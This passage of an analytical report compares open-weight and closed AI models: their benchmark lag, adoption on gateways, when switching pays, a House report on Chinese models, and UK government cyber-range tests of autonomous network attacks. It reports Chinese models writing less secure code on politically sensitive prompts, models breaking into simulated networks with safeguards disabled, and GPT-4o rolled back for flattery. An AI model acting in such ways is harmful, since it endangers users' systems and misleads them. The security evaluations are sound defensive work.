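These two results are weak evidence that open models fell further behind. In October, Epoch described 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Epoch has since revised o3's score upwards, and the two models are 3 points apart in its September 2026 table. October's 7 points and May's 8 points are therefore not quite on the same scale. The extra month of lag is also small compared with the differences in lag between individual open models.

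### Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and two models from April

Epoch AI's September table has the scores and dates needed to calculate any single model's lag and gap. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scored 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to reach that level, on 5 March, so Kimi K3's lag was 133 days, or 4.4 months. The best model on the day Kimi K3 was released was Claude Fable 5, which scored 5.2 points higher.

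GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, came out a month earlier with a score of 152.0. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, 6.9 months before, and Fable 5 was 10.5 points ahead. Two open-weight models from April add to the comparison:

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First model at that level | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | 7.6 points |
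| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 months | 12.5 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months | 10.5 points |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months | 5.2 points |

The two April models came out four days apart and differ by less than 2 points, but their lags differ by three and a half months. Their gaps differ by almost 5 points, mostly because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, between the two releases. If DeepSeek had released its model two days earlier, its gap would have been 9.3 points instead of 12.5, and its lag would hardly have changed.

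A user would notice the difference between the two summer models on difficult tasks. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 where Fable 5 scores 50%, the ECI formula predicts about 26% for Kimi K3 and 11% for GLM-5.2. How close open models appear to the frontier depends on which one is cited, with Kimi K3 making them look close and DeepSeek-V4-Pro making them look distant.

The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Without OpenAI's expensive "Pro" versions, the first closed model to reach Kimi K3's level was GPT-5.5, and the lag shrinks from 4.4 months to 2.8. Error in the scores matters too. Kimi K3's score has a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. If every other score is right, its lag would be 7.1 months at the bottom of that interval and 2.8 months at the top. The equivalent range for GLM-5.2 is 6.1 to 8.3 months.

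Epoch's average lag for 2026 is shorter than its average gap of 8 points suggests, since the frontier gains 14 points a year and takes about seven months to gain 8. One reason is that the frontier moves in jumps, which tends to shorten a lag counted from release dates. GLM-5.2's lag, for example, is counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which scored a point higher. A smooth trend line through the frontier models would have reached GLM-5.2's score of 152.0 some weeks before that release.

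### A longer lag on private tests

A study of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026 found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose makers try to keep the questions secret. Epoch's figure of four months is at the bottom of the public range.

The study used nine public and eight private benchmarks. For most of them, the researchers set a threshold at every five percentage points and recorded when the first closed model and the first open model crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such comparisons, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks.

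The result is based only on thresholds that an open model has already crossed. It therefore describes how long ago closed models reached open models' current level, and it can't predict how long open models will take to reach today's frontier.

One likely reason for the difference is that developers train for tests they know. Keeping a test private keeps its questions out of the training data, but developers can still train on similar tasks. The researchers suspect that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests, because large closed labs have more business customers to learn from, but they call this speculation.

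Another possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US agencies concluded that six leading Chinese developers had done this to American models on an industrial scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Distillation is a cheap way to catch up on questions like those the developer has put to the stronger model. The developer has fewer answers to copy for other questions, so a distilled model could do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere. But test-focused training alone would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the scores how much distillation contributes.

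Results on unfamiliar tasks fit both explanations. Epoch AI tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task few developers are likely to have trained for, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so if the rise was steady, seven months corresponds to about 36 percentage points. Barry reports a similar lag in hacking ability in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has also found closed models more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores.

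Some of the difference between public and private tests may come from how the tests are run. To keep their questions secret, WeirdML, METR and Epoch avoid sending them to Chinese developers and use other companies that host the same open models. A faulty set-up at one of those hosts can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Closed models may also have had an advantage on two of the private benchmarks, because OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and testing closed models on ARC-AGI meant sending its questions to their developers' services. These effects would have to add up to about four months to explain the whole difference.

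### The position in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) extends the comparison to 3 December using a different scale, Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

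Raschka also gives 93 days for the same model, which is the lag plus the model's age on 3 December (29 days). The 93-day figure is more relevant to someone deciding in December whether to adopt the model. Claude Fable 5.2 had meanwhile raised the best score to 368, but points on that scale are not comparable with ECI points.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Ergo's weights came out on 1 December. The leading Chinese and American open models were thus about three months apart, a bigger gap than the one between the leading Chinese model and the best closed models when it was released.

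The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at release, compared with 133 on the ECI. The oldest model Raschka mentions, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from July 2024, was 71 days behind. Counting back 71 days gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, using a different mix of benchmarks, says DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024. Open models therefore took about two months or about seven to catch up with GPT-4o, depending on the index.

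Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, and calculates that closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio assumes that the closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months. If it doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates, the same lag would mean tasks twice as long. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, adds that either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours. That claim is too generous if it rests on 50% horizons, because a model fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon.

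It is also unclear whether open models are catching up. In Raschka's figures for three leading Chinese releases, the lag falls from 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) to 95 (Kimi K3) and 64 (Kimi K3.1 Pro), but the study of 17 benchmarks found a growing lag over the part of that period it covers. Extending a trend from so few releases is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin looked at a similar chart and forecast that an open model at the frontier would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, the best open model was three months behind the best closed models.

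### On a single gaming graphics card

Kimi K3.1 Pro and its rivals are far too large for a home computer, and models small enough to run on one lag further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

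More recent scores suggest a lag of a year or more. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, has 35 billion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits each, they take up about 17.5 gigabytes, so they fit into the card's 32 gigabytes. The model's ECI score was 145.0, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed almost exactly 12 months earlier. The best model available when Qwen came out was 13.5 points ahead. The 90% interval for Qwen's score corresponds to a lag of 8 to 16 months. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released the same month, was about 15 months behind. Compression can also reduce quality, which would lengthen both lags.

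Ahmad Osman expects even slower progress. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), he predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called the forecast conservative. Closed models reached that level in November 2025, so desktop models would trail them by about two years. Even so, anyone with an RTX 5090 can already run a model that would have been among the best in the world in early 2025, without an internet connection or paying for tokens.

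### Why companies accept the lag

Price is the most obvious reason to use an open model. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and cost 30% as much. It scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60% as much. These percentages compare list prices per token, not the cost of completing a task.

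Lambert argues in Interconnects that the cost of a task falls enormously once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A company with a fixed task can therefore stop following the frontier once an open model does the job, but a company looking for new uses can't. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expects open models to spread most in repetitive automation. Closed labs may pull ahead on other work by training directly on user feedback, which developers of downloadable models mostly don't see.

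Price alone doesn't explain why buyers choose open models, because small closed models are cheap too. GPT-5.6 Luna came out a week before Kimi K3 and is only one point behind it on the ECI. Since OpenAI's price cut, Luna has cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Buyers who choose an open model over Luna usually want something that OpenAI doesn't sell.

Airbnb has adapted Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Both jobs are repetitive, and the company has plenty of past examples to train on. A specialized model that is months behind on general benchmarks may do them as well as the newest closed model.

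Airbnb runs these models on servers in the United States, so its customers' messages don't go to Alibaba. It also decides when to change versions, so it can keep a version of Qwen that works and test a replacement when it has time. But Airbnb, or a contractor, has to operate the servers and fix whatever goes wrong.

Other companies build products on open models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, trained its Composer 2 model from one of Moonshot's. The delivery company DoorDash told investigators that it had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing and operations for each. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid any Chinese developer.

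### The House chairmen's report

Those details come from an investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November 2026. In the report's foreword, they compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

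On security, the chairmen argue that a company that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and they believe that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. Bot Mutiny reports that they also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Ordinary testing could miss this behaviour. The chairmen also worry that downloaded models could be used in attacks, because anyone can strip their safeguards.

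The chairmen also expect Chinese developers to charge more once customers depend on them. They note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, from work on federal contracts and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids, with a narrow waiver process. They also propose an American programme for open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They don't propose a general ban on private use.

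*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen also warn that removing Chinese models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The companies' evidence only partly supports this warning. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model does not require sending engineers to cell towers, as replacing network equipment can, and companies that keep up with new releases already replace models regularly.

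Finding the Chinese models could take longer than replacing them. Customers learned that Composer 2 was based on one only after an independent developer identified it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it, rename it and build it into another product, so a government agency might use a Chinese model without knowing. A bill of materials would address that problem, whether or not Congress also passed the bans.

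One argument against the bans is the committees' own finding that hosting a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. US hosting doesn't address insecure code or bias that a developer has trained into the model, but a company can test for those and restrict what the model is allowed to do. A ban on contractors also wouldn't stop attackers from downloading the weights.

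Curbs on Chinese AI would also make AI more expensive for American companies and consumers, according to Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in that conclusion, but the chairmen concede that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility. In the ranking they used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

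Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the report came out, which makes it easier to estimate how far a ban would set contractors back. By Raschka's figures, a contractor that had to replace Kimi K3.1 Pro with Ergo would go from three months behind the frontier to six, which would matter mainly for difficult work. The contractor could instead switch to a closed American model, but it would lose control over which version it runs. According to Mozilla, the US government had considered a broader ban earlier in the year and decided against it.

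China itself could cut off the supply of new versions. The chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI in a July speech, but also for security and control. Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them. Companies could keep using models they had already downloaded, but at the frontier's recent pace those models would fall another 14 ECI points behind in a year.

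## Which versions customers run, and why some keep old ones

The best public evidence of how quickly customers change models comes from gateways, which are services that pass customers' requests to models from many developers. A gateway's operator can count how much traffic each version gets. Data from two gateways, Vercel and OpenRouter, show that most traffic moves to new models within weeks, while a sizeable minority of customers keep using their existing models.

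### A half-life of six weeks

Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported in November that AI models had a half-life of six weeks, according to data from Vercel, and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. "Half-life" could mean the time in which a model's traffic halves, or the age that splits all traffic into two equal parts. The two are the same if releases come at a steady rate and every model starts with the same amount of traffic. In that case, the share of traffic on models less than w weeks old is:

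share = 1 − 2^(−w/6)

This gives 63% for two months, 78% for three months, and 95% for six months. The first figure fits the report that most traffic was on models less than two months old.

OpenRouter's figures are similar. In November 2026, 84% of its tokens went to models less than three months old, according to ifanr's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* ("Humans are no longer AI's biggest users", 2026). The same formula gives a half-life of about five weeks.

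However, rapid platform growth can produce figures like these even if customers don't switch models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the platform processed about 39 times as many tokens in the week of 9 November as in the same week of 2025, so its traffic doubled roughly every ten weeks. If no existing customer had changed models and all the additional traffic had gone to the newest ones, about 60% of tokens would still have gone to models less than three months old. To reach 84%, customers would also have had to move about 60% of the older traffic to those models.

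Shifts between versions of the same model are better evidence of switching. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over most of the Sonnet family's traffic by its first full month, although earlier versions remained available. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports a faster change for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which accounted for 76% of its family's June tokens after barely two weeks on the gateway.

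Customers also move between developers. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's market share among the four leading closed developers peaked at 68% in June, ifanr reports. In September, GPT-6 Astra brought OpenAI to 39%, just behind Anthropic's 40%. Anthropic then recovered to 52% with Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Gemini 4 Neon raised Google's share from 19% to 34% in two weeks.

### New models, but rarely the best ones

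Most tokens go to models that are new but well behind the frontier. Of the ten highest-ranked models on Artificial Analysis' index, only Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 received more than 1% of OpenRouter's tokens in November. Earlier in the year, Tunguz (2026) similarly found in *Model Release Exhaustion* that, among OpenRouter's most-used models, about 84% of tokens went to ones below the state of the art. (The match with the 84% for new models is a coincidence.) The six models that handled most of those tokens delivered about 77% of the best model's performance at 2.5% of the cost of Claude Fable 5.

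Most of this traffic comes from agents. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request, because agents reread their earlier work at every step. By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but 21% of requests. A developer who runs an agent all day has a strong reason to use a cheap model for the routine steps.

Open-weight models have benefited most. On Vercel's gateway, their share of tokens rose fivefold in four months:

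| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports the August figures in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* and calculates from them that a token from a closed model cost 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model. Vercel works out spending from list prices, so the last column does not reflect any discounts large customers negotiated.

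DeepSeek accounts for much of the rise in open-weight use. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, its share of tokens was below 1% in April, but by July only Anthropic's was larger. DeepSeek's V4 Flash alone handled almost a fifth of all tokens that month. The open-weight total would fall sharply if DeepSeek's customers returned to closed models, though it would hardly change if they switched to another developer's open-weight model.

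On OpenRouter, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% at the start of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, but closed models still accounted for almost three quarters of spending. In October and November, for example, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 33% of the tokens used to write code. Claude Opus 5.5 handled 3.5% but accounted for 27% of the spending on coding, because it cost $0.59 per million tokens after caching, compared with about $0.02 for the DeepSeek model.

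Token counts therefore exaggerate how far customers have abandoned the best closed models, and spending understates how much they use cheap ones. But spending on programming is also shifting. Anthropic's share of it on OpenRouter fell from a peak of 76% in January to 39% in November, while the combined share of Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek reached 34%, up from 4% a year earlier.

### The customers who stay

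Counting customers instead of tokens makes older models look much more popular. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) list the models that most teams used between mid-August and mid-November:

| Model | Released | Teams that used it | Teams for which it was the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 | 15.8% | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 10.2% | 3.7% |
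| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 7.0% | 3.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by then about 17 months old, was the main model for almost as many teams as Opus 5.5 was. Including teams on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at least one in ten relied mainly on a model from 2025. The period covered probably inflates the count for older models slightly, since a team that switched in October may still count under its previous model.

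Both counts can be right, because a few customers send most of the tokens. If ten teams send 95% of the tokens and always use the newest model, while ninety small teams stay on an old one, then 95% of tokens go to the newest model even though 90% of customers use an old one. Large customers also don't replace all their models at once. In April, teams with more than ten million requests a month regularly used 35 models on average, while those with 1,000 to 10,000 requests used three.

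The oldest model in Vercel's top ten was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, released in January 2024 and used by 8.5% of teams. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning. Lists from different models are not comparable, so a company that changes its embedding model has to reprocess its whole archive, which may not be worth doing for a slightly better search.

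Some customers keep using the old version of a model even after a small update. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with data to 6 September, show 12.4 trillion tokens for the July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash and 5.2 trillion for the April version. More than five weeks after the update, the older version still had about 30% of the two versions' combined traffic.

*The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that five months after a group of customers starts using a model, between high single digits and about 40% of them still use it, depending on the model. Software companies typically keep about 90% over the same period. Keeping 8% of customers, at the bottom of Tunguz's range, corresponds to a customer half-life of six weeks, and keeping 40% corresponds to about 16 weeks.

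A model's earliest customers tend to be its most loyal. *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) uses Cinderella's slipper as a metaphor for the first model that solves a particular problem. Customers who had that problem build their work around the model and have little reason to leave. Later customers could already choose among several adequate models, and they move on more easily. On this view, a developer wins lasting customers by being first with a useful ability, even if a rival overtakes it a month later.

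The theory is plausible, but it is hard to tell from usage data whether customers are satisfied with an old model or have just neglected to switch. A program that somebody wrote in 2025 and forgot about will keep sending requests to the same model, and in the data it will look like a customer who prefers that model. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the underlying study, was also a joint project of OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that employs Aubakirova and has put money into OpenRouter.

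### Whom the gateways leave out

Vercel and OpenRouter make money when customers use many models, and they attract customers who want to. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said in July that businesses had largely stopped building everything around one AI developer, according to cxm.world's *Vercel’s CEO Just Declared the Single AI Vendor Model Dead* (2026). Rauch is less likely to see businesses that rely on one developer, because they have little need for a gateway. The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in November (EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026)).

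There is more reason to doubt their explanations than their counts. In April, back-office agents used 15% of Vercel's tokens and accounted for 6% of spending, which made them one of the cheapest uses per token. Vercel nevertheless wrote that back-office customers pay for stronger reasoning because mistakes are expensive. In June, these agents used 5% of tokens and accounted for 14% of spending, which made them the most expensive use per token. Their price per token, relative to the average, had risen about sevenfold in two months. A few large customers arriving or leaving would explain that better than a general change in how much offices value accuracy.

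OpenRouter says that its rankings do not cover the whole market and exclude traffic that customers send directly to a developer. The largest group missing is people who use chat apps. Most of them stay on the default model, so the company's choice of default affects them far more than any ranking of models does. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that before GPT-5 fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day. Such models had been available for almost a year. Within days of GPT-5's launch, when ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, the shares rose to 7% and 24%.

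Many large firms allow only models that their security and legal departments have approved. These firms appear to adopt models more slowly than Vercel's totals suggest. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens on Vercel, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used one in production. In August, Rauch called enterprise adoption "still early". Cautious customers are becoming more important to OpenRouter, though. The share of its user revenue that came from accounts that forbid companies from storing their data rose from 9% to 22% over the year studied.

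Government agencies often have to wait even longer. A US federal agency normally cannot use a cloud service until the service has a security authorization, and the authorized service may not include a new model when the public gets access to it. We can therefore infer little from a half-life of six weeks about which model a tax office's chatbot uses.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, then 15 months old, from ChatGPT. GPT-5 scored much higher on benchmarks, but many users wanted the old model back. Some had lost a tone that suited their writing or a routine that worked. Others described GPT-4o's removal as the loss of a friend.

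Altman promised within about a day that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of the model's qualities. Programmers were hardly affected, because GPT-4o had stayed available through the API.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. At ChatGPT's size, that is hundreds of thousands of people, and it probably understates how many would have liked to keep the model, since free users could not select it and subscribers had to pick it from a menu.

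No benchmark measures what those people lost. A customer who values a familiar manner can be worse off with a more capable model, and the developer may not be able to reproduce that manner on purpose. But liking a model's manner isn't always a good reason to keep it, because a model that agrees with everything can be pleasant and still do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

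### Why businesses keep old versions

A company's software may depend on small details of one model's behavior, such as how it formats dates or when it refuses requests. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from others fell from 84% to 51%.

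The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A person could quickly delete the formatting marks, and the code would work. But a program that expected only code would still have failed, and a business would have had to fix it. The models in that study are long gone, but the same problem recurs with each new version.

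In regulated work, retesting can involve an outside authority. The maker of a medical device in the United States generally needs a new review if a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2024, Food and Drug Administration guidance has explained how makers of AI devices can get a plan for future changes approved in advance. Such a plan works best for changes the maker can predict and test in a set way, and a switch to an underlying model that does not yet exist is harder to describe beforehand.

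A new model may also be less dependable than the old one. Claude Fable 5 was popular from the start, and within four days of its release on 9 June it received 22 requests on Vercel's gateway for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. On 12 June, a US export-control directive took effect, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 until 1 July. The suspension forced customers who had moved everything to Fable 5 to move back at once, but it didn't affect those who had waited.

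Notice periods limit how long a business can put off replacing an old model. As described earlier, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models in its API. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, and it gave about 62 days for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which it scheduled to retire on 15 June 2026, according to SoftwareSeni's *The Model Release Treadmill* (2026). A company that needs three months to test and approve a replacement can finish within OpenAI's minimum notice period, but with Anthropic's it must start before the notice arrives.

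In the API, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were almost 13 months old when they were retired, and GPT-5 will be 16 months old when OpenAI shuts it down. SoftwareSeni also says that the working life of a model is shrinking from 12–18 months towards six, which is too pessimistic for API customers. The description fits ChatGPT better, where GPT-5.1 lasted only about four months.

### When switching pays

A simple rule is to switch when the gain before the next switch will exceed the cost of this one:

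monthly gain × months until the next switch > cost of retesting

The monthly gain is what the newer model saves in fees and staff time, plus the value of any better results, minus whatever it does worse. The cost of retesting includes any rewriting and approvals. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

| Use | Monthly gain | Months until next switch | Total gain | Cost of retesting | Switch? |
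|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting emails | $60 | 6 | $360 | $2,000 | No |
| Programming agent | $4,000 | 3 | $12,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Programming agent, switching every month | $4,000 | 1 | $4,000 | $6,000 | No |
| Medical software | $5,000 | 12 | $60,000 | $150,000 | No |

The two programming rows differ only in how long the company keeps its new model. The gain easily justifies switching every three months, but not every month. A company that upgrades at each release can therefore lose money even though every new model is better than the last.

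Customers may be able to get some of the apparent gain from a new model without switching. The average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and the end of November, but cheaper new models contributed only 3 percentage points of that, ifanr reports. Most of the fall came from better caching, a shift towards open-weight models and the growth of agents, which mostly send cheap input. Customers of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash could also choose among 50 hosting companies, whose prices differed by a factor of 17. Customers who change hosts still need to check for speed and faults, but they can usually keep the same prompts. They should make these savings first and count only what remains as a gain from switching models.

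An approaching retirement changes the calculation, because the customer will have to pay for retesting anyway. Suppose the email model in the first row will shut down in six months. If its owner switches now to a version that will last another year, the owner only pays the $2,000 sooner, and the $360 is a net gain. If the replacement will shut down in seven months, it is better to wait and choose a newer one closer to the deadline.

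The rule can also help set a regular schedule. Suppose that a customer loses nothing right after switching, but that the loss from using an older model then grows by k dollars a month, every month. If each switch costs c dollars and the customer switches every m months, the average monthly cost is:

c/m + k × m/2

The average monthly cost is lowest when m, the number of months between switches, is the square root of 2c/k. With a switching cost (c) of $6,000 and a loss that grows by $500 a month (k), the best interval is about five months, for an average cost of $2,450 a month. Switching every four or six months costs $2,500 a month, so the exact date hardly matters. Switching every month costs $6,250 a month, and switching once a year costs $3,500 a month. In practice the loss jumps when new models come out, so it makes sense to move a planned switch by a few weeks to catch a major release.

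Cheaper testing shortens the best interval between switches. An automatic test that cuts the same customer's switching cost from $6,000 to $300 reduces the best interval from about five months to about five weeks. That is close to the half-life in the gateway data, and Vercel describes changing models on its gateway as little more than a change of settings. For the maker of medical software, whose switching cost is $150,000 and whose loss grows at the same rate, the best interval is about two years, longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has recently kept most models available.

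## Computer security: what a few months' difference meant in tests

A company can decide how often to replace its own models, but not which models attackers use against it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks how fast that threat is growing. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, a model beat AISI's small, weakly defended range for the first time. By November, two models had beaten its hardest range in every completed run.

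### From a weak network to a hardened one

The small network is called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the attack on it as 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI planted the weaknesses deliberately, and nobody defends the network while the model attacks it.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had never completed it. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5,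 also from April, succeeded in 2 of 10.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the US security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. AISI did not plant a route through this network, and it told the models only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

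| Model | Released | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

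AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasizes that the models found routes nobody had deliberately put in the range. Along the way, they did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

### What the simulation left out

Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons and that the machines lacked the latest updates.

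A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively began like an attacker who already had a foothold. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test the two stages separately, starting one outside the network and the other inside.

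AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget, better software around the model or a person guiding it might have produced stronger results.

These limits make it hard to say how a real company would fare, but they don't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed, because AISI tested all three on the same range with their safeguards off. Thesis9 notes that Sol might still have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures show only that it fell short under this test's conditions.

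The security research firm Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as Sol's 51%. A company whose staff watch the network closely may therefore be safer than the Zero Energy results suggest.

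### Thirty steps in a row

The ECI puts GPT-6 Astra about 8 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which hardly suggests a change from no successes to eleven out of eleven. The index contains almost no security tests, but even an average of many short security tests would understate the difference. An attack on a network consists of many steps, and one failure can end it. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

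chance of completing n steps = p^n

For an attack of 30 steps, this gives:

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed before a failure | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.6 | 4% |
| 95% | 14.9 | 21% |
| 98% | 22.3 | 55% |
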